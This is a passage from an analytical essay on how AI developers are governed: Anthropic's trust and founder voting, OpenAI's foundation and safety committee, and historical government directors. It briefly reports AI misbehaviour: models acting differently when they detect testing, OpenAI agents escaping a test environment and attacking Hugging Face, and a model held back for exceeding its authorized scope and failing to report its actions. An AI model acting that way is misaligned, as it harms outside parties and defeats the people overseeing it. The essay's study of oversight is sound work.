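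The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. Each founder still in Founder LLC gets one vote, so four of the seven can decide. If there is no majority, the share follows the split among the public's Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the public. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three remained, two of them could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote, even if they had given away nearly all their own stock.

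The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Control by a group of seven probably protects better than control by one person against an individual's bad judgment or temporary lapses. It protects less well against errors the whole group shares, which may be more likely because the founders left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since.

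Anthropic's board will become staggered once Class F is gone, according to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?* Directors will fall into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A shares would then need more than one election to replace all the directors those shares elect. The staggered board may also make it harder for the trust to dismiss the directors it elects, because Delaware's default rule for such boards allows removal only for cause unless the company's charter makes an exception.

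Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's rule on independent nominating committees as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board, not because of the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust is supposed to keep management from choosing directors, but it is also the legal reason that the president can help choose them. Her place on the committee matters more because the committee apparently has a say over one of the trust's seats as well as the founders' seats.

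### The seventh director

Press reports disagree about how many directors the trust picks. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust chooses four of the seven. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says the trust elects three and the other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control.

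Head Topics is a weak source, because it used AI to help condense Ortutay's article, but its account fits Anthropic's own wording. On the prospectus's cover page, Anthropic writes that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who will hold a majority of the authorized seats. A majority of seven is four, so if the trust elects only three alone, the seventh director must also be a Class T director. The word "generally" allows for a seat that needs someone else's consent. Both reports are probably right, and the trust has four seats but controls only three of them alone. The Journal's report also came out four days before the public prospectus, when this detail would have been easy to miss.

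Six of the seats are split, three to each side, and the seventh is under shared consent. Suppose for simplicity that each group of three votes as a bloc and everyone attends. Directors owe their duties to the whole company and needn't vote this way, but the blocs show how many votes each side can count on.

| Proposal | Seventh sides with the trust's three | Seventh sides with the other three | Seventh seat is empty |
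| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trust's directors move to replace the chief executive | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–4 | Fails 3–3 |
| Management asks the board to approve a release, and the trust's directors object | Fails 3–4 | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–3 |
| Management goes ahead without asking, and the trust's directors move to stop it | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–4 | Fails 3–3 |

A tied motion fails, so an empty seat favors whoever doesn't need the board's approval, which is usually management. The trust's three directors could block a release with a tie if the board has to approve it in advance, but they can't stop one if management can release the model on its own authority. The rules about which decisions must go to the board could therefore matter as much as who sits on it.

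The nominating committee can keep the seat empty by withholding consent. This would also constrain the founders, who couldn't pass anything over the objections of the trust's directors, but they could probably tolerate a deadlock for longer than the trust could. If Head Topics is right about the committee, the trust can't win a contested vote without a director whom the founders' side has accepted.

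Under Delaware's default rules, the trust could not get around this by changing who sits on the committee. The board sets up its own committees, so the trust would need a majority of the board to replace the members, and it would need the seventh director to get that majority. The charter might, however, fix the committee's membership in some other way.

The seventh director might be the most independent member of the board. The trust can threaten to remove its other three directors, and the founders have the votes to remove the three on their side, but neither can remove the seventh alone. This resembles the mutual veto that Bebchuk and Hamdani considered the minimum for a director who has to resist a controlling shareholder. Their worry that the controller has the advantage in such bargaining also applies here, because the founders know the company and the candidates better than the trustees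 do.

### Whether the trust can block decisions

According to the Journal's report, as Bilanz printed it, the trust can also block important company decisions. The material Anthropic and its lawyers have published supports a narrower claim.

In 2023 Anthropic described "protective provisions" in the Class T stock that entitle the trust to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Notice gives trustees time to object, talk to directors or replace them, but it doesn't let them veto the action. AI Lab Watch found that the charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice before the sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, and would have preferred the rule to apply from 2%. Five days is little time for trustees with other jobs to understand a complicated transaction and find a replacement director.

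The prospectus's cover page likewise gives Class T no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The trust's only veto was over changes to its own powers, and stockholders had a way around it.

The Journal may have meant that the trust has an undisclosed veto, or that it can block decisions through the directors it elects. The second reading would be accurate as long as those directors agree with the trustees and have the votes. Without evidence of a separate veto, it's safer to assume that the trust elects directors and gets some advance notice of their decisions.

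### Who can change or end the trust

The override is where critics and defenders disagree most. Morley and his co-authors describe three ways to change the trust or its rights in the original design:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This was possible only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority.
- A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

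Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe" and said that the supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Neither the company nor its lawyers gave a percentage at the time, but the charter contained the thresholds. AI Lab Watch noticed that the charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve any charter amendment that changed the trust. On a board of five, that means four directors, so the trust could block an amendment once it had chosen two who were loyal to it. On a board of seven, it would mean six. If the listed company has kept this rule, the trust's own three directors can block such amendments without the seventh director's help.

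That protection has a gap, because the charter is only one of the documents that give the trust its powers. Another is the trust agreement, the contract that sets up the trust. AI Lab Watch couldn't see the agreement and suspected that it gave stockholders most of their leverage. Two years later, four days before the public prospectus, the Journal still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. US rules generally require a company to file its important governance contracts with a prospectus, so that description may have been out of date within days. The majority needed to end or change the trust isn't on the prospectus's cover page.

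AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that if stockholders can overrule, change or abolish the trust, Anthropic hasn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. Trustees who know stockholders have these powers might never try, and outsiders who saw no conflict couldn't tell whether the trustees agreed with the stockholders or feared them.

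*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School regard the same feature as the best part of the design. Their argument starts with Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli license. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever holdings, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

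Fried argues that guardians whom nobody can remove may push until the company finds a way to break them. If investors can end the trust by supermajority, he expects the trustees to use their power but back off before investors revolt. This is plausible for most disputes, but less comforting for the rare case the trust exists to handle, in which the safe decision would cost investors a fortune and nearly all of them oppose it. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement is untested.

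Gioino's article came out in June 2026, before the founders had their Class F shares. Those shares may have changed who can override the trust, depending on whether they count in an override vote. The thresholds below are invented, and the real rules may require separate votes by class, but the arithmetic shows how much the founders would matter either way. If Class F counts, the founders start with about 61% of the votes, and nobody can override the trust without them. If only Class A counts, the founders hold about 22% of the votes.

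| Majority needed to override | Class F counts: share of outside votes the founders would need | Only Class A counts: share of outside votes needed without the founders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 14% | 86% |
| 75% | 35% | 97% |
| 85% | 61% | Impossible |

Outside investors would struggle to abolish the trust against the founders' wishes in any of these cases, and in some of them the founders could abolish it with modest support. This should reassure anyone who mainly fears impatient investors, since the founders say they are committed to the mission and could protect the trust. But it should worry anyone who fears that the founders themselves will misjudge a risk, because the people the trust is supposed to check would have the largest say over whether it survives.

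The right to enforce the trust is similarly lopsided. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue, so its agreement has to give that right to someone else. According to Morley et al., the agreement gives it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. AI Lab Watch worried that this gave them a way to control the trustees. An independent person later told the blog that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break their own rules. Even so, most of those who can sue would lose money if the trustees were too strict, while the public, which would have a grievance if they were too lenient, has no right to sue.

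### Doubts about the people

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, those trustees picked others, and the chief executive was consulted on each choice. Even without any pressure, trustees who think well of Anthropic's leaders could keep choosing people who agree with them. Cohen and his co-authors found this selection problem with stock analysts, and financial independence doesn't prevent it. Turnover helps somewhat, since four of the five original trustees have left and people like Bernanke and Fontaine had established reputations before they were involved with Anthropic. They have more to lose from looking like a rubber stamp than they could gain from pleasing the company. But the consultations are private, so it's hard to know how much the company's opinion influences the trustees' choices.

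Frazier fairly calls the trust a gamble on five people's character, though one-year terms make it a smaller gamble than life appointments would. The trustees can decline to reappoint a colleague who proves unfit. But if most of them are unfit, they will still choose their own successors, and only the override or the courts could then provide a remedy.

Matheny and Christiano brought expertise in AI risk to the original trust, but by mid-2026 its members came from global health, national security and economics. Kingston thought this group might cover foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of an AI system less well. Stubbs, a scientist who advises the US government on national security, has since joined, which helps with technical judgment but doesn't replace an expert on AI alignment. The trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models themselves,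 but they need to know enough about AI risk to recognize a director who knows too little about it.

The directors they have chosen mostly come from running large organizations. When the trust chose Hastings, Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quoted Shah on the new director's leadership experience and philanthropy. Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan for getting new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry, which is relevant experience for a director who may have to decide whether a product is safe enough. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI safety researcher, so they will depend heavily on what the company's staff tell them.

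Trustees can't profit from Anthropic, but the directors they choose can. Hastings holds 9,410 shares through stock awards, according to Financial Express. At the expected valuation those would be worth very roughly $800,000, which is unlikely to sway a billionaire. A charitable fund he set up has also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. He couldn't spend that money on himself, but he'd presumably like the fund to do well. Financial Express also reports a proposed purchase of about $3 million connected with Liddell. Such holdings are ordinary for company directors, but they give people who vote on releases a financial interest in the company.

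### Doubts about what the trust can do

In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust should concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions. The trustees could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders have a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even if this means losing a race to market. Anthropic never meant the trust to run the company. On this view, the trust's lack of day-to-day power isn't a flaw, because a chief executive who knows that most of the board answers to the trust will think about safety before anyone has to intervene.

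The trust works only if its trustees find out when something has gone wrong. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) accepts that the structure protects Anthropic from market pressure but thinks its weak point is monitoring. In five decades of corporate scandals, from Equity Funding to FTX, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. At an AI company, even the staff may not know. Gadinis notes Anthropic's warnings in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. The trustees' right to ask for information helps only if they know what to ask and the company has the answer. Anthropic has promised to accept evaluators working inside the company, who might supply some of the information the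 trustees lack.

Fried raises the opposite concern, that the trust could slow the company down, since managers and investors now also need the agreement of the trust or its directors. Some delay is surely intended at a company that worries about releasing dangerous models. But delay for no good reason would be a real problem, and the trustees' early record of filling vacancies isn't reassuring.

Investors have a simpler complaint, which is that they supply money and get almost no control. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* lists other warnings, that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or win a takeover the company doesn't want, and that the interests of the trust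 and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

The usual defense of weak shareholder rights is that investors know the terms and can put their money elsewhere. Unequal votes are also common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Ritter's figures, which go back to 1980, also show that technology companies with unequal votes outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with one class of stock lagged by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that weak shareholder rights cause good returns, because founders of the most promising companies may be in the best position to demand extra votes. The defense also doesn't cover the public, which would bear much of the harm from a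 dangerous model and can't avoid that risk by declining to buy shares.

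## OpenAI: a foundation that appoints the board, under terms agreed with two attorneys general

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's board has had a public fight with the company's managers. It lost that fight within days in November 2023, even though it had acted within its legal rights. OpenAI has since reorganized on terms it negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit foundation now appoints every director of the company, and a committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

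### November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled a large commercial business. The board chose its own members, so investors and employees could not vote directors on or off. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

Employees then threatened to leave, and investors put heavy pressure on the board. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts. An outside review later found that the directors had removed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

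Former directors have put more weight on safety. Courthouse News Service reports that at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors described raising concerns about the company's safety processes. One of them, the AI safety researcher Helen Toner, called the original mission "deeply related" to safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman also suggested in testimony that OpenAI wasn't properly fulfilling its mission.

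The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Part-time directors learn about safety mostly from the chief executive and his staff, so if they stop trusting him, they can't oversee safety well, even if no particular model has alarmed them. Musk's lawyers also stood to benefit from evidence that OpenAI had drifted from its mission, so safety probably got more attention at the trial than it would have in a neutral inquiry.

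The board had the right to dismiss Altman, and nobody legally overrode it. But it needed the staff to keep working and the investors to keep paying, and both groups could make the decision too damaging to uphold. The directors' duty to the mission may even have favored giving in. If most of the staff had left to build the same technology elsewhere, the board would have controlled an organization with little remaining influence over AI. Fried expects roughly this to happen to guardians whom investors can't remove.

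A board should find smaller decisions easier to defend. An employee may quit over the loss of a chief executive, but probably not over a model that comes out six weeks late. The power to delay releases could therefore be more useful in practice than the power to dismiss the chief executive, although it looks weaker.

### The terms of 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. As attorney general, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which under OpenAI's mission means all of humanity. After she and Bonta intervened, OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit kept control. Jennings announced in October 2025 that she would not object,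 and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her conditions. Bonta's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, but its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the Foundation keeps those shares, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but both agreements use the word "sole" only for the power to appoint, so someone else might be able to remove a director too, though not choose the replacement.

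The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines
- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or (with an exception for certain Class B shares) create other stock that votes on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the foundation's rights as holder of Class N

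These terms protect the foundation well against investors. Neither agreement lets stockholders end its control by a supermajority vote, as Anthropic's stockholders can with its trust. The foundation's directors decide whether it gives up its Class N shares. Neither agreement gives anyone else a say in choosing those directors, so the foundation's board apparently still chooses its own members, as it did in 2023.

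The terms are stricter than ordinary benefit corporation law on safety and security issues. OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on these issues, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, regards this as the most important concession the attorneys general won.

The board's decisions can depend heavily on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation. Suppose the board has to decide whether to spend another month testing a model before launch. Directors must ignore the lost revenue if they treat this as a safety question, but may weigh it if they treat it as a scheduling question. The same directors could therefore reach different decisions depending on the wording of the agenda.

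### Attorneys general who fill no seats

The attorneys general set conditions, but they do not nominate, appoint or dismiss anyone. Their influence comes from information and the threat of going to court.

Under the California Attorney General's terms, the foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The state can hire experts to study the proposal and charge the foundation for the reasonable cost. The foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee are to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff are to be available four times a year. The Delaware Department of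 Justice also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

The memorandum doesn't forbid the foundation from giving up its right to appoint directors. The attorney general would have about three weeks to review such a plan and, if necessary, challenge it under the state's general powers over charities. That is still much longer than the five days Anthropic's trust originally got before a large transfer of shares.

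Disputes about the memorandum itself go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. It contains no schedule of fines, so it's hard to predict what a breach would cost OpenAI. Bonta's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, which gives the state another argument if it later finds that OpenAI left out something important.

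An outside enforcer of this kind has one clear advantage over a trustee or director, because OpenAI's staff and investors can't drive it out by threatening to leave. But they may influence it in other ways. The memorandum opens with praise for the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to California, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there. A state official who wants both safety and local jobs could hesitate to sue a company that might move away. There's no evidence that this has influenced Bonta, but it is how governments ordinarily develop an interest in the companies they oversee.

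Outsiders also have to take much of the enforcement on trust. The foundation and the company were to sign a contract defining the safety committee's approval right and give a copy to the attorney general. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so the public can't check whether the company is following it.

### From a safety test to a release

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, before the restructuring (Alger, 2024, *OpenAI Board establishes Safety and Security Committee*). That September, the board remade it as an oversight body with the power to stop releases. Its members then, according to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*, were the chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, a director since 2018; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. All four were OpenAI directors, so heise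 online questioned how independent the committee could be.

A decision to release a powerful model now goes through three stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The foundation's committee can require further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

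The sources differ on how strong the third stage is. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main document on severe risks, the committee "provides oversight" of leaders' decisions. The California memorandum promises it "an effective approval right" in line with earlier practice. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, that the committee has the final say on releases.

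It matters whether the committee must approve a release or only has a right to intervene. If its approval is required, managers have to bring the model to the committee, and indecision delays the launch. If it can only intervene, the launch goes ahead unless the committee acts, and managers have less reason to inform it promptly. The committee probably does review important models in advance. Its members reportedly looked at the o1 model before its release in 2024, and Kolter has testified about a "final review". The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, which may explain why it describes the committee's role so modestly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

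The committee's authority over unreleased models is less clear. The committee oversees development and deployment and can require "mitigation measures", which would seem to include a pause in training. But the strongest measure named in either agreement is halting a release, and the worst incident of 2026 involved models that OpenAI was still testing.

The first two stages also have less legal backing than the third. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, to comply with California and European law. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI risks penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, but that this framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. It also mostly covers models released to outsiders. So OpenAI could presumably weaken the advisory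 group without breaking the framework that California enforces, but it would have to notify the attorney general before weakening the committee.

### Kolter and Christiano

The agreements require the committee's chair to sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and Kolter meets this condition. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors get, but he has no vote there and does not share the directors' responsibility for the company's profits.

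OpenAI also had a year from the restructuring to make sure that at least one other director served only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two directors outside the company's board, including the chair. California's wording differs slightly, referring to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, an existing director would have had to leave the company's board, reducing the overlap between the two boards by one. Adding Christiano left every shared director in place. California may well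 have meant only someone in office by the deadline, in which case he satisfies both conditions.

Christiano doesn't look like a sympathetic pick, judging by the opinions he held before he got the seat, which is how Cohen and his co-authors judged stock analysts. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, but he has spent much of his career warning about the technology that the company builds. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stresses that these are rough personal estimates.

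Christiano also writes that joining is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is good advice, but the committee does most of its work in private, so outsiders will have trouble judging his work this way.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests frontier models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. The foundation says he will recuse himself at the center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal deals with the direct conflict, but the government loses his help in testing any company's models.

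### The committee's record in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

The two formal delays are some evidence against one criticism of the restructuring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calling the nonprofit's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The delays would be stronger evidence if Kolter had said which models the committee delayed, for how long, and how many it had reviewed in total. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a more demanding committee than two in fifty.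 The lack of pushback could mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, or that the committee only asked for delays they didn't much mind.

That July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had missed or underestimated several warnings. They linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it wasn't required, and they resumed testing on 7 July after the agents had crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier problems.

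OpenAI then paused some training, held back its largest training run for longer and, in September, decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the public record, the committee played very little part in these decisions.

| Decision | Public account of it | Committee's documented part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two model delays, before mid-May 2026 | Kolter's testimony | Requested both |
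| Review of the Hugging Face attack, from July | OpenAI's statement to the press | Oversight of the review |
| Two-week pause in some frontier training, after the attack | OpenAI's own posts | None |
| Longer hold on the largest run, until 28 August | OpenAI's own posts | None |
| Halt to training of some advanced models, September | Press reports | None |
| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Statement by OpenAI's head of safety systems | None |

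The second row is based on a spokesperson's statement to Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review along with outside advisers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the fullest account of the summer pauses. It describes new network controls, monitoring and safety requirements but doesn't mention the committee. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed down because its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks. Israel National News mentions the September halt in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, its report on GPT-6.1 Astra.

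CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. The decision to hold off on releasing the model seems to have come at the second stage of the release process, before the committee would have needed to use its power.

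The committee may have insisted on some of these decisions in private. It may also have influenced managers without acting, if they expected it to insist and moved first. Or managers may have acted entirely on their own. Outsiders couldn't tell these three cases apart, and Сизов reports that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the incidents by early September.

The pauses reflect well on OpenAI's managers whichever explanation is right, but managers can end a pause they imposed on themselves whenever they want. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place, and hasn't said whether anyone outside management had to agree. Nor has it said whether anyone outside management had to agree to the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having "Critical" cyber capabilities, its highest level of risk. Shortly before releasing the model in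 September, OpenAI published its reasons for thinking the safeguards sufficient. If the committee really has an approval right, it presumably approved the release, and OpenAI could have said so without harming itself.

### Directors on both boards

Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, has a more basic objection. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

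In September 2026, just before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain found that every foundation director except Kolter also served on the company's board. That includes Altman, so the chief executive sits on the board that chooses the directors who supervise him. The two newest shared directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

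This weakens the foundation's power to remove directors more than its power to appoint them. To dismiss most of the company's board, the foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues, so shared directors face little risk of removal. In practice, the company's board is close to a self-perpetuating body, with two additional members who can take part in its meetings but can't vote in them.

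The safety committee is a partial exception. If D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone are all still members, two of its five members now serve only the foundation. Those two would have a majority if one director who sits on both boards voted with them.

Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, so that they put the mission ahead of private interests. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company helps teach the foundation's directors how to stay independent of it. The training may help, but it's a weak remedy for a conflict that comes from serving on both boards.

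Separate boards would have drawbacks too. Directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it, and a foundation board with no shared members might depend on managers' summaries. Two boards with different members could also deadlock in an emergency. But Kolter's and Christiano's observer seats avoid most of the first problem, and OpenAI could give more directors the same rights. The case for having nearly all the directors serve on both boards is therefore fairly weak.

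Even without the overlap, the foundation would have an interest in profit. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost it about $2 billion. In March 2026 it planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year. A foundation director with no personal stake could sincerely believe that the medical research lost to the delay would outweigh the gain in safety. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions should exclude this argument, since the foundation is a stockholder. But a director could reply that the grants are part of the mission.

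Aprill also thinks the final terms are stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants and had little real control over the business. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, agrees. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. In 2026 the group added that the safeguards were notably weaker than those in OpenAI's original structure, which had also capped investors' profits.

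Both of Aprill's points are right. The written terms would probably stop investors from taking control of the board against the foundation's wishes, and they give the safety committee a clear right to delay a model. They offer much less assurance when a decision would badly hurt the company, because most of the people who would have to make it are also responsible for the company's success.

Such a decision may also have become harder to sustain since 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft as part of the restructuring. A company with commitments of that size can probably absorb a delay of a few weeks, but a year-long pause might threaten its survival, and its staff, investors and suppliers would all say so.

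The foundation's willingness to use its powers may be as much of a problem as the powers themselves. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. Yet the California memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board settles disputes about what is reasonable. If the committee lacks help, the foundation could probably have demanded it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe oversight, but it's an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

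### Musk's lawsuit and a possible listing

Litigation hasn't changed who appoints OpenAI's board. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued, arguing that its leaders had abandoned the charitable mission to enrich themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Unless an appeal succeeds, the foundation will keep its power to appoint the board. The public might never have heard of the committee's two formal delays if Kolter hadn't had to testify in the case.

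A stock market listing is more likely to change the arrangement. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and has asked the company to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The California terms offer some protection. OpenAI would generally need the foundation's written approval to sell shares that vote on directors, and the foundation would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to reduce its own rights. But most of the people who would give that approval also sit on the company's board.

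## Directors and overseers appointed by a government

The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms with OpenAI but appoint none of its directors. A government that wanted more influence over an AI developer could put directors on the company's board or appoint officials to supervise it from outside. The United States has done both in other industries. The directors it appointed have mostly achieved little. The outside officials have had much more power, but since June 2026 the President can probably dismiss nearly all of them without giving a reason.

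### Government directors on company boards

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about Amtrak, includes a short history of government-appointed directors. The table adds two later or better-known examples, the mortgage companies and US Steel.

| Company | Directors the President could appoint | What the government wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
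| Second Bank of the United States, 1816 | 5 of 25 | A say in a bank that held its deposits and in which it owned 20% of the stock |
| Union Pacific Railroad, 1862 | 2, then 5 of 20 from 1864 | Protection for the land and loans it had given the railroad |
| Comsat, a satellite company, 1962 | 3 of 15 | A public voice in a privately funded company with government-given advantages |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, until 2008 | 5 of 18 at each | A steady supply of home loans |
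| US Steel, 2025 | 1, plus vetoes over certain decisions | American plants and jobs after a Japanese takeover |

The President never had a majority at any of these companies, so his directors could win a vote only by persuading others.

The Second Bank's government directors had the most dramatic effect. President Andrew Jackson wanted to destroy the bank, and in 1833 he asked them to investigate it. They reported that its president was spending the bank's money on political publications and that the other directors had kept them off an important committee. Jackson used the report to justify moving the government's deposits elsewhere. The Senate, where the bank had many supporters, then refused to confirm the directors for another term. Their effect came from the information they gave Jackson rather than from their votes, and Jackson had already made up his mind about the bank.

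Congress gave Union Pacific's government directors clearer instructions. From 1864 they were entitled to seats on the company's committees and had to answer the Interior Secretary's questions about the company. They still didn't prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which the railroad's insiders overpaid a construction company they owned. One government director, Congressman James Brooks, obtained shares in the construction company through his son-in-law, and the House censured him in 1873.

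Congress didn't say what the President's three directors on Comsat's board should do differently from the other twelve, so it's hard to know what those three were supposed to add.

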